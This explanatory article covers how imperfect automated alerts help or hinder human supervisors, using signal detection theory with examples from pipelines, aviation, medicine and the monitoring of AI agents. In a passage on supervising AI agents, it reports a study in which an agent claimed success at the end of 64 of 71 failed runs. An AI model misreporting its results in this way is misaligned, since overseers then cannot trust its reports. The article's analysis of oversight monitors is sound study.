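# The value of imperfect automated warnings to human supervisors

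## What an alert does for a supervisor and how it can be wrong

An automated alert is a signal that a machine gives a person when its measurements suggest that something needs attention. Examples include smoke detectors, cockpit collision warnings, hospital patient monitors and software that marks suspicious spots on medical scans. More recently, developers have built alerts for people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. All of these alerts sometimes miss real problems and sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. Psychologists and engineers have studied since the 1960s how such imperfect alerts affect the people who receive them. In some cases the alerts help people detect more problems or leave them more attention for other work, but in others people would have done better without them.

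### A leak alarm in a control room

A pipeline controller monitors pumps, valves and pressures along stretches of buried pipe that nobody can easily inspect. Leak-detection software sounds an alarm when, for example, less fluid seems to leave the pipe than went in. *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), a report to the US Department of Transportation, reviewed the leaks that operators of hazardous-liquid pipelines had reported between January 2010 and July 2012. Such software was working during 86 of these leaks and was the first to identify 17 of them (20%). Members of the public were the first to identify a larger share, 45 of the 197 releases along the pipeline routes (23%).

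The 20% is probably lower than the share of leaks that the software detected, because it excludes leaks that someone else, such as a farmer, reported before the alarm sounded. The incident files cover only leaks, so nobody can tell from them how often the alarm sounded when the pipe was intact. After an alarm, someone still has to confirm the leak and shut the line down. Shaw and colleagues suspect that in several of the larger releases, company procedures let controllers ignore alarms or restart the pumps.

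A detector that is first to notice one leak in five can still be worth having. The software's value depends on how many of those 17 leaks the controller would have noticed anyway, how much later, and how many false alarms the controller had to check.

*CURA* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an AI agent as it clicks and types through a computer task, and alerts an overseer when the run seems to be going wrong. The monitor caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of the runs that were going well.

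### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An event is whatever the alert is meant to detect, such as a leak, a tumour or an agent's harmful action. There are four possible outcomes. A hit is an alert when there is an event, and a miss is an event with no alert. A false alarm is an alert when there is no event, and a correct rejection is the absence of both.

In a 2007 experiment, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to hold a cursor on a target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles of their own. An alert helped them detect these conflicts, and the experimenters controlled how often it was wrong. One version had a higher threshold, meaning it needed stronger evidence of a conflict before it sounded, and another had a lower threshold.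 The predictive values in the table are calculated from the experiment's counts.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 46 conflicts) | 36 | 42 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms (of 34 harmless aircraft) | 10 | 16 |
| Correct rejections | 24 | 18 |
| Hit rate | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.71 | 0.82 |

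The hit rate is the share of events for which the alert sounds, here 36 of 46. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events for which it sounds, here 10 of 34. Both rates describe the detector. A pilot who has just heard an alert needs to know the chance that it is true. This is the positive predictive value, here 36 true alerts out of 46. The negative predictive value is the chance that a silence is correct. With the higher threshold, 24 of 34 silences were correct, so nearly three in ten aircraft that triggered no alert were on a conflict course.

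Predictive values depend on the base rate, the share of all cases that are events. In the experiment it was 46 of 80, far higher than in most real work. Suppose that only one aircraft in a hundred were on a conflict course and that the first alert kept its hit rate of 0.78 and its false-alarm rate of 0.29. Among 10,000 aircraft, it would sound for 78 of the 100 conflicts and for about 2,870 of the 9,900 harmless aircraft. Fewer than 3% of its alerts would be true, though more than 99% of the aircraft that triggered no alert would be harmless. Low base rates are why Wickens and Colcombe report that well over half of the alerts in some real air traffic systems may be false.

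### Why misses trade against false alarms

A leak detector works indirectly, by measuring the difference between the fluid that enters a pipe and the fluid that leaves it. An intact pipe also shows differences, because meters are inexact and the amount of fluid held in the line is uncertain. A small leak makes the difference somewhat larger on average, so a middling difference could come from a leaking pipe or a sound one. The designer therefore has to choose a threshold, the size of difference at which the alarm goes off. As Swets (1992) explains in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, thresholds convert evidence that is a matter of degree into a yes or a no.

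Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, gives this a simple mathematical form. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set it out for alerts. Plot the evidence from all the non-events as one bell curve and the evidence from all the events as another, further to the right. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written d′. Where the curves overlap, no threshold separates the cases cleanly. Moving it left turns some misses into hits and some correct rejections into false alarms, and moving it right does the reverse. Sensitivity can be worked out from the two rates:

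d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the pilots' alert with the higher threshold this gives 1.33. With the lower threshold it gives about 1.4, nearly the same, although the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both rose a good deal. The two versions were about equally good at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, and they made their errors in different places. For a sense of scale, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes two alarm systems for a task in which half the products were faulty: a d′ of 1.05 made 70% of alarms and 70% of silences correct, and it took a d′ of 2.6 to reach 90%.

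The *CURA* monitor for computer-use agents shows the same trade-off. It caught 41% of failures when the tolerated false-alarm rate was 10%, and 56% when that rate was raised to 20%.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan explain in *Better Decisions through Science* that diagnosis in general can be improved in two ways, and both apply to detectors. Better evidence raises accuracy and can reduce misses and false alarms at once. A better threshold only balances the two errors more sensibly, given the base rate and the harm each error does. The threshold should be higher when events are rare and lower when misses are very harmful. According to Wickens and Colcombe, designers mostly choose a low threshold because they assume that a miss is more harmful than a false alarm.

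Standard signal detection theory assumes that everything is either an event or a non-event, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. This assumption fits a ruptured pipe better than an aircraft that passes at 3.1 miles. It becomes awkward when Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who check AI outputs for unfairness. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed a computer-use agent's work had a subjective sense of what counted as correct, and it changed as they went along. Someone has to define a hit in such a task before anyone can calculate a hit rate.

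### The alerted monitor

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, gave the standard description of a detector paired with a human supervisor, with automated factories, flight decks and power plants in mind. An automated monitor checks the process against preset criteria and alerts a person, called the alerted monitor, who may then look at the data, confirm or reject the alarm and take action. Both use noisy and partly overlapping information about the same process, and the person makes the final decision.

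The four outcomes therefore apply twice, once to the alert alone and once to the software and controller as a pair. A leak that the software misses is still a hit for the pair if the controller spots the pressure drop. A false alarm that the controller correctly dismisses does no harm beyond the time it takes to check. But if the controller dismisses an alert for a real leak as another false alarm, the pair misses a leak that the software detected.

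Sorkin and Woods concluded that the alert threshold that works best for a detector on its own is generally not the one that works best for the detector and its human supervisor together. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) illustrates this with a smoke alarm that, to save lives, is tuned to react to even the faintest trace of smoke. It goes off so often that the residents learn to ignore it, which leaves them less safe than a less sensitive alarm would.

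Wickens and Colcombe describe a person's response to an alert with two terms from earlier work by Joachim Meyer. Compliance means acting as if there were an event when the alert sounds, and reliance means acting as if there were none while it is silent. A controller who shuts the line down at every alarm complies fully, and one who never looks at the pressure readings between alarms relies fully. The two need separate names because false alarms tend to wear down compliance, while misses tend to wear down reliance. Neither compliance nor reliance is good or bad in itself. For example, a controller who complies fully acts on every false alarm, but the alarms have no effect if the controller never complies.

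Another disadvantage of misses is that they give the person nothing to react to. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched several automated displays at once and failed to notice the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms.

Supervisors also don't always act in response to an alert. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) examines air traffic controllers, who watch the same aircraft as their alerting system. They sometimes act before the alert sounds, and at other times hear it and wait until they know more. A simple count could score that wait as a failure to comply when it may be good judgement.

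### Three settings

The same alert can be much more valuable in one job than in another, depending largely on who else is looking, how long there is to correct an error, and whether a miss can be undone.

| Setting | Who else is looking? | How long to correct an error? | Can a miss be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory: a person oversees a process that an automated system runs, and steps in when needed | Sometimes colleagues or the public | Minutes to hours | Often in part, if someone notices soon enough |
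| Interactive: a person and an AI system work on the same item in turns | The person and the system, in alternation | Until the result goes into use | Usually, in a later turn |
| Costly-miss perception: a person searches for an event whose miss does serious harm | Often nobody | Until the case moves on | No |

Pipeline controllers are supervisors, and so are people who work with robot teams. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues describe how the operator's role in such teams shifts from controlling one robot to supervising several. Damage in these settings usually grows with time, so a late detection still has some value. Among 68 pipeline releases with recorded shutdown times, Shaw and colleagues found that the line was down within 14 minutes in 32 cases and took between one hour and almost two days to shut down in eight. A supervisor of AI agents has less outside help than a pipeline controller,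 since no passer-by will phone in a fault, and the agent's own reports are unreliable. In the tests of *CURA*, the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of 71 failed runs and never declared failure.

In an interactive setting, a programmer asks for code, reads it, asks for a change and reads again. Each turn is a chance to fix earlier errors, but only if somebody notices them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about as confident on the tasks where they detected defects badly as on those where they detected them well.

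A miss can do serious harm in perceptual tasks such as screening luggage for weapons or reading scans for cancer. The decision is hard to reverse once the bag is on board or the patient has gone home.

The answers to the three questions determine the setting, whatever the industry. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary. One of its examples is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient. The radiologist's role is supervision, but if the report leaves out a tumour, the stakes are those of a costly-miss task. Someone supervising an agent that has permission to delete files with no backup is in much the same position.

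### Better than what, for whom, and on which measure

An alert is valuable if the same person does the same task better with it than without it. This test is easy to confuse with other standards. Gaube and colleagues, for instance, list three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: the person takes over when the system fails, the person detects its errors, or the person and system together outperform either one alone. An alert can help without meeting the third standard. If a supervisor finds half of all faults alone and three quarters with an alert that would have found 80% by itself, the alert has improved the supervisor's work, although the two together find fewer faults than the alert would alone.

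Supervisors often detect problems poorly without alerts. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the crews of armoured vehicles and similar teams, concludes that people are not well suited to watching for infrequent signals, particularly when they are short of sleep. Even a mediocre alert can therefore help, though it may not. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, viewers raised more false alarms of their own when the computer marked the wrong place than when it gave no mark.

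Averages can also hide who benefits. Gadala and colleagues gave 47 people a simulated spell-checker, which alerts users to misspelled words, and varied its threshold. The better setting depended on the combination of the user's ability and the text's difficulty. For stronger spellers on easier passages, the lower threshold cut errors by 30%. People were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that served them better, so asking them would not have reliably identified it. *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* reports that supervisors of robot teams made faster and better decisions with alerts, and that supervisors who trusted automation more performed better with alerts.

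Studies of alerts can measure events caught, unneeded interventions, or the time and attention left for other work, and an alert may change one of these without changing the others. In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, operators searched a simulated disaster site with several robots, with or without alarms for robot failures. The alarms did not change the area searched or the number of victims found, but operators who received all the alarms detected both the failures and the victims faster. A study that counted only the victims found would have shown no benefit.

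A system can also do well on one of these measures by doing worse on another. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests AI systems that sort computer-security alerts and decide which ones a human analyst should see. Such a system can reduce the analysts' workload by any amount if it dismisses more alerts, so the paper insists that workload be read together with the share of attacks missed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) combines both sides of this trade-off in one figure. It scores AI supervisors of other agents by the net damage they prevent, and counts an intervention in a run that would have succeeded as a false alarm. One supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, intervened in 8 of 25 such runs, which shifted the result by less than a point. Unneeded interventions did little harm in that environment, but on a pipeline each one could mean stopping the flow.

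## When an alert that misses events still helps

When an alert sounds for a real event, a person is usually more likely to detect the event than they would have been alone. When the alert misses an event, they may do as well as they would have without it, or worse because the silence reassured them. The alert helps overall if it adds more detections than this reassurance prevents.

### The condition for benefit

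Suppose an alert has a hit rate of h, and the person who receives it detects a share u of all events when working without it. With the alert, they detect a share a of the events for which it sounds and a share s of the events for which it stays silent. Their aided detection rate is the average of a and s, weighted by how many events fall into each group:

aided detection = h·a + (1 − h)·s

Without the alert, the person would have detected a share u of both groups. Subtracting u gives the change that the alert makes:

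change in detection = h(a − u) − (1 − h)(u − s)

The alert raises detection when the gain on events that set it off, h(a − u), is greater than the loss on events it misses, (1 − h)(u − s).

If the person stays as watchful when the alert is silent as they were without it, s equals u and the silence does not reduce detection. Any alert with a above u then raises detection, however many events it misses. Even an alert that sounded for one event in ten would help a little, because the person would have had to detect the other nine unaided anyway.

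Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, derived an equivalent equation for people who look for breast cancer on X-rays with software that marks suspicious spots. They warn that the gain is smaller if the reader and the software tend to miss the same cancers, which the single value of u above does not account for. Their equation also implies that even if the software marked every cancer, readers would find only the share a, because they would dismiss some of the marks. Detection could rise above a only if the readers also changed.

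### Ten thousand cases

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. A person monitors 10,000 cases, of which 100 are events, and detects 70 of the events when working alone (u = 0.70). An alert with a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 5% sounds for 60 of the events and for 495 of the 9,900 non-events. Of these 555 alerts, 11% are true. The table shows how many events the person detects with this alert, depending on how they respond to it.

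| Response to the alert | a | s | Detected of the 60 events with an alert | Detected of the 40 events without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks alerts well, stays watchful | 0.95 | 0.70 | 57 | 28 | 85 |
| Checks alerts well, less watchful in silence | 0.95 | 0.40 | 57 | 16 | 73 |
| Break-even | 0.95 | 0.325 | 57 | 13 | 70 |
| Gains nothing from alerts, less watchful in silence | 0.70 | 0.40 | 42 | 16 | 58 |

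With the alert, a person who stays watchful detects 85 events instead of 70, even though the alert alone detects fewer events than the person does. If silence lowers s to 0.40, the gain shrinks from 15 events to three. If s falls below 0.325, the person would do better without the alert. In the last row, the person no longer takes alerts seriously but still finds silence reassuring, and detects 12 fewer events than they would alone.

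When an alert has a lower hit rate, less complacency is enough to cancel its benefit. If the hit rate were 0.20, s would have to stay above about 0.64 for the alert to help.

The difference between a and s is a poor measure of how much the alert helps. It is 0.25 in the first row and 0.55 in the second, where the alert helps much less. A trial in which everyone has the alert can measure a and s but not u, so it cannot establish whether the alert helps. Strigini and colleagues similarly note that a person who receives wrong advice may not perform as they would with no advice.

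The difference between readers' miss rates with and without the software's mark helps designers decide which of the software's misses to reduce. In a hypothetical example, Strigini and colleagues divide cancers into easy ones (90%) and difficult ones (10%). Readers miss 14% of the easy cancers that the software marks and 18% of those it doesn't. For difficult cancers, the figures are 40% and 90%. Overall, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers this only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though difficult cancers are much rarer.

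Only 11% of the alerts in the worked example are true, mainly because events are rare, as with the aircraft alerts described earlier. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) advises managers not to reject an otherwise good detector just because most of its alarms are false. It gives the example of an imaginary cargo scanner that detects 90% of threats, although only 15% of its alarms are true.

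Some hospitals use alerts with similar figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at four US health systems. At a threshold that gave a hit rate of 60%, the false-alarm rate ranged from 4% to 17%, and 13% to 26% of alerts were true.

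### What each extra event costs

Extra detections have to be worth the work and the mistakes that come with them. Let L be the loss from a missed event, c the cost of checking an alert, and F the loss from an unneeded intervention, meaning that the person acts when there is no event. The alert pays if

L × (extra events detected) > c × (alerts checked) + F × (extra unneeded interventions)

In the favourable case, the person checks 555 alerts and detects 15 more events, so each extra event takes 37 checks. Leaving unneeded interventions aside, the alert is worth using if preventing a miss is worth more than the effort of 37 checks. At two minutes per check, that is about an hour and a quarter of work, which is little for catching a ruptured pipeline but a lot for catching a spelling mistake. If s falls to 0.40, each extra event takes 185 checks, or just over six hours.

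Unneeded interventions can add considerably to the burden of an alert. Suppose the person wrongly acts on 2% of the false alarms, about ten in all, and each of these mistakes is as bad as having to do 100 checks. A miss would then have to be worse than about 100 checks for the alert to be worthwhile.

An alert can also reduce unneeded interventions. In *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support*, 15 readers using an AI tool detected fractures in 80% of the patients who had them, up from 72% without the tool. They also correctly cleared 85% of the patients without fractures, up from 81%.

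In some cases this reduction is the whole benefit. Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which a person and an alert each have a d′ of 1, half of all cases are events, and a miss is twice as bad as an unneeded intervention. The best policy is to act on weaker evidence than usual when the alert sounds and to require stronger evidence when it is silent. Calculating the results from their thresholds shows that the person detects about 88% of events with or without the alert, but acts on 45% of non-events instead of 58%. Here s is only 0.57, and the person is right to let it fall that far, because silence is evidence that there is no event. By the detection condition alone, this alert would appear to have no benefit. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), AI advice never increases the total loss from errors for a person who weighs it perfectly, but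 it may not increase detections.

Studies of hospital alerts often report the number needed to evaluate, which is how many alerts staff must check to find one true one. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends it as one measure of the burden on staff. In the worked example, this number is about nine, but each extra event detected takes 37 checks, because the person would have detected 42 of the 60 events behind the true alerts anyway. The number needed to evaluate understates the checks required per extra event whenever staff would have noticed many of the events themselves.

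The calculation above treats early and late detections the same, but an alert may still help with those 42 events if it leads to earlier detection. Wong and colleagues found that correct sepsis alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before clinicians first ordered tests or treatment that suggested they suspected sepsis.

The number of checks also depends on what counts as a case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the same sepsis software at another medical centre. When they counted only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, 14.5% of alerts were true (about one in seven). When they counted every score separately, 4% were (one in 25). The rate is closer to 14.5% for a nurse who checks a patient once and then silences the alert, and closer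 to 4% for one who has to respond each time.

The number of checks needed for each extra detection also depends on other people's work. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency head scans, 176 of which showed bleeding. The algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first reader had missed, but a second reader found 16 of these without help. In a hospital that already uses two readers, the flags could add at most eight detections, so each one would take three times as many checks as with a single reader.

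Two versions of an alert can be compared by how many extra alarms the more sensitive one produces for each extra event it catches. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* compares two alarm rules for a 24-bed ward of frail older patients. Every ten days, the more sensitive rule flagged about one more true event and produced about 14 more alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long nurses take to check an alarm and how likely they were to notice the patient's decline anyway.

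Doctors can use a formal method, decision curve analysis, to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, start from the number of biopsies a doctor would be willing to do to find one dangerous prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten accepts nine unneeded biopsies for each cancer found, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. For this doctor, the "net benefit" of a test is the number of cancers it finds minus one-ninth of the number of unneeded biopsies. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* traces the formula to Peirce in 1884.

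Vickers and colleagues imagine a test that finds only 40% of dangerous cancers and raises a false alarm for 10% of men without one, in a group where one man in ten has such a cancer. Among 100 men, it finds four cancers and leads to nine unneeded biopsies. For a doctor willing to do at most 10 biopsies to find one cancer, nine unneeded biopsies cancel out one cancer found, so the test's net benefit is three. Biopsying everyone finds all ten cancers, but the 90 unneeded biopsies reduce the net benefit to zero, the same as biopsying no one. The test is therefore better for this doctor than either alternative, even though it misses most cancers. A doctor willing to do 20 biopsies per cancer should biopsy everyone, because the net benefit is 5.3, compared with 3.5 for the test.

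The alert in the worked example would be unacceptable to either doctor if each of its 37 checks were a biopsy, but it could be well worth using if each check were a glance at a second gauge. A second machine can also reduce the supervisor's work by doing most of the checks. Cazares adds a second scanner, more accurate but more complex and expensive, that examines only the 590 items that set off the first. Together, the two scanners raise 113 alarms, of which 78% are true, and detect 88 of the 100 threats, compared with 90 for the first scanner alone.

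### What the calculation assumes

The benefit depends on the person responding to the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023 staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model. If the person in the example responded to a random 13% of alerts and ignored the rest, they would detect only about two extra events instead of 15. They would also do proportionally fewer checks, so each extra event would still take 37 checks.

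The person also has to stay watchful when the alert is silent. People sometimes do. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 52 cases in which most of the radiologists were right about a fracture that the AI had missed. But Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found the opposite in a small experiment with five radiologists. On four X-rays that showed cancer, the radiologists' miss rate was 2.7% without AI and between 21% and 33% when they were shown an AI result that wrongly labeled the X-rays normal. An explicit "normal" may be more misleading than silence. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, found that non-experts missed fewer cancers when a message appeared only for suspected cancers than when every image carried a verdict.

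To achieve a high a with few unneeded interventions, a person must be able to tell true alerts from false ones. Someone who acted on every alert would have an a of 1 but would intervene unnecessarily 495 times. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, readers initially missed 117 abnormalities on chest X-rays and accepted the software's correct mark for 78 of them (67%). At that rate, a person who detects 70% of events alone would have an a of 0.90, slightly below the 0.95 in the example. Experienced readers also reject correct marks. AI had flagged 13 of the 45 cancers that the second reader missed in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

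Finally, the calculation counts every detected event as a loss avoided, which is true only if the person can still correct the error. *Predicting scheduled hospital attendance with artificial intelligence* puts the cost of a missed scan appointment at £150 and that of a reminder call at £6. If calls always worked on patients who were going to miss their appointments, the hospital could afford 25 calls for each such patient. The paper assumes that only a third of these calls work, which lowers the number to about eight. If the person in the worked example could correct only a third of the extra events they detected, each loss avoided would take 111 checks instead of 37.

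## How much a person and an alert can detect together

The worked example assumed values for a and s, the shares of events that the person detects when the alert sounds and when it is silent. In practice, how many events a person can detect for a given number of unneeded interventions depends on how well the person and the alert each distinguish events from non-events. Meyer and Kuchar, building on Sorkin and Woods, treat the person and the alert as two detectors and calculate the best performance they can achieve together.

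### Why one person needs two cutoffs

Like a leak detector, a person needs a threshold for acting on their own evidence. Researchers often call this threshold a cutoff. Meyer and Kuchar put the evidence on a scale whose zero is midway between the average non-event and the average event, so someone with a cutoff below zero acts on fairly weak evidence.

The best cutoff depends on the base rate, p, and on the losses from a missed event, L, and from an unneeded intervention, F. The person should act when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an event as from a non-event, where

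β = (1 − p)/p × F/L

If one case in a hundred is an event and the two errors are equally bad, β is 99, so only very strong evidence justifies acting. If a miss is instead 99 times as bad as an unneeded intervention, β falls to 1. The cutoff's position on the evidence scale is ln(β) divided by the person's d′.

Meyer and Kuchar's earlier example had two detectors with a d′ of 1, a base rate of 50% and misses twice as bad as unneeded interventions. This makes β 0.5, and the best cutoff for the person working alone is −0.693. The alert's threshold gives it a hit rate of 0.79 and a false-alarm rate of 0.42. The chance of an event rises from 50% to 65% when the alert sounds and falls to 27% when it is silent. Replacing p in the formula with these chances moves the person's best cutoff to −1.321 when the alert sounds and 0.313 when it is silent.

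With these cutoffs, the person always acts on evidence above 0.313 and never acts on evidence below −1.321, whatever the alert does. The alert determines the decision only in the cases in between, about half of the total.

The base rate and the losses move both cutoffs by the same amount, so they don't affect the distance between the cutoffs. That distance is greater when the alert is more accurate and smaller when the person is more able. It is 1.63 in the example, but would be 0.82 for a person with a d′ of 2.

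### The most the pair can achieve

With the two cutoffs, the pair in the example performs like a single detector with a d′ of 1.3, compared with 1 for either member alone.

The pair could do slightly better if the alert also passed on the strength of its evidence. The person could then add the two pieces of evidence together, giving each a weight equal to its source's d′. Events and non-events would differ on this total by d′₁² + d′₂² on average. Independent noise partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the total would be only the square root of that sum. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the upper limit for two independent detectors:

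combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

For two detectors with a d′ of 1, the limit is 1.41. A yes/no alert cannot reach it, because it sounds the same for overwhelming evidence as for evidence that barely crosses its threshold. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best possible result for such alerts by trying different alert thresholds and giving the person the ideal cutoffs each time. They found that a simple formula comes close to the results, where d′H is the person's sensitivity and d′A is the alert's:

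combined d′ ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3·d′H·d′A)

| Person's d′ | Alert's d′ | Limit with full evidence | Computed maximum with a yes/no alert | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 2.10 |

*Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions* points out that the approximation assumes the alert has the best threshold for the pair. The approximation also fails when one detector is much weaker than the other. If the alert's d′ is less than 0.3 times the person's, the formula gives the pair a lower d′ than the person has alone. That can't be the best possible result, since the person could ignore the alert.

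The strongest alert in the table helps the person most, raising d′ from 1 for the person alone to 2.06 for the pair. But the alert alone would reach 2, so the person adds little. The pair outperforms its better member by the most when the two have similar abilities. When both have a d′ of 1, working together adds 0.3, which raises the share of correct decisions from 69% to 74% if half the cases are events and misses and false alarms are equally bad.

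The ideal cutoffs show why detectors of unequal ability add so little to each other. Suppose again that half the cases are events, both errors are equally bad, and the alert's threshold is midway between the two averages. An alert with a d′ of 0.5 is then right 60% of the time, so the person should move their cutoff by only 0.4 in either direction, which affects only close decisions. An alert with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time, and when it is silent, the person should raise their cutoff to 1.67. Only 12% of the events that the alert misses give the person evidence that strong, so the person can rarely correct its misses. When abilities are similar, each detector's evidence can settle many cases in which the other's is weak.

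### Too much weight or too little

Few people know how far apart their cutoffs should be, so Meyer and Kuchar also calculated what happens when a person sets them too close together, giving the alert too little weight, or too far apart, giving it too much. The table applies their model to a person with a d′ of 1, under the same conditions as in the previous paragraph.

| Distance between the person's cutoffs | Pair's d′ with an alert of 0.5 | With an alert of 1 | With an alert of 2 |
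|---|---|---|---|
| None (ignores the alert) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the ideal | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.86 |
| Ideal | 1.08 | 1.30 | 2.06 |
| Twice the ideal | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Three times the ideal | 0.87 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited (always follows the alert) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With the weak alert, a person who sets the cutoffs twice as far apart as is ideal loses almost all of the benefit, and one who sets them three times as far apart does worse than they would alone. With the strong alert, a person who sets the cutoffs half as far apart as is ideal does much better than they would alone, but worse than the alert would by itself. When the person and the alert are equally able, the person can set the cutoffs too far apart or too close together without the pair doing worse than either would alone.

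In this model, an alert harms a person only if it is less accurate than they are and they give it too much weight. A person who gives a good alert too little weight loses some of its value but still does better than they would without it.

People can give an alert too little weight or too much. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants mostly moved their cutoffs less than a valid alert justified, but they also kept responding to warnings unrelated to the true state of the system. How these mistakes arise depends largely on what people learn from using the alert.

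### Six assumptions behind the limit

Meyer and Kuchar's calculations assume that:

1. The person and the system as a whole gain and lose from the same outcomes.
2. An outcome costs or benefits the person equally whether or not the alert sounded.
3. Evidence from events and from non-events follows two bell curves of equal width, and an alert does not change these curves.
4. Events occur independently over time.
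5. Among events, and likewise among non-events, the person's evidence is unrelated to the alert's.
6. Every decision is a yes or a no.

Real work can violate any of these. For example, a pipeline controller might get in more trouble for missing a leak after dismissing an alarm than for missing a leak that set off no alarm. The controller would then have a personal reason to comply with alarms more than the formula recommends.

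The assumption that an alert leaves the person's evidence unchanged is also doubtful. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment in which people's ability to tell events from non-events seemed to depend on whether an alert was present, perhaps because they looked more carefully when it was. If an alert prompts a closer look, the person and the alert together could exceed the calculated maximum. But a person who looks less carefully when there is no alert loses sensitivity, and could then perform worse than before they had the alert, even if it is a strong one.

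Meyer and Kuchar also leave out the effort that an alert may save the person or add to their work.

### When both miss the same events

The assumption most likely to make the limit too generous is that the two sources of evidence are unrelated. If the person and the alert both depend on the same faulty meter or blurred image, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that both have the same d′ and that their noise has a correlation of r. Even if the alert passed on its full evidence, the pair could reach only

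combined d′ = d′ × √(2/(1 + r))

If two detectors each have a d′ of 1, a correlation of 0.5 between them lowers the limit on their combined d′ from 1.41 to 1.15. With a correlation of 1, the second detector adds nothing.

The alert in the worked example would add much less if its detections overlapped more with the person's. The example assumed that the person alone would detect 70% of both the 60 events that set off the alert and the 40 that did not. Suppose instead that they would detect 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, which is still 70 events in total (54 plus 16). With the alert, they detect 95% of the first group, or 57 events, and the same 16 of the second. The total is 73, so the gain is three events instead of 15.

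The total was also 73 for the person who became less watchful when the alert was silent. Here the person stays equally watchful, and the gain is small because the alert mostly sounds for events they would have noticed anyway. Strigini and colleagues describe how hard it is to tell these two situations apart when people read mammograms with software. If readers do much better on cancers that the software marks, they may be depending on the marks, or the marked cancers may be easier to see.

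An alert adds more when it tends to detect the events that the person would miss. If the person alone would detect only 60% of the events that set off the alert but 85% of the others, the total without the alert is again 70, and the alert raises it to 91. Strigini and colleagues point out that software could therefore be very useful if it were especially good at detecting the cancers that readers find hardest, even if it were much worse at most others.

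They built two models of shared misses. In the first, the reader examines the X-ray alone, then looks at the software's marks and considers every marked spot as carefully as those they noticed themselves. A cancer then escapes notice only if both overlook it:

chance that both overlook a cancer = (software's rate × reader's rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the software and the reader tend to have trouble with the same cancers. In the earlier example, where one cancer in ten is difficult, the software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. Suppose that readers miss 5% of easy cancers and 50% of difficult ones. If the software and the reader err independently within each group, both miss 2.4% of all cancers, whereas multiplying their average miss rates gives only 1.0%.

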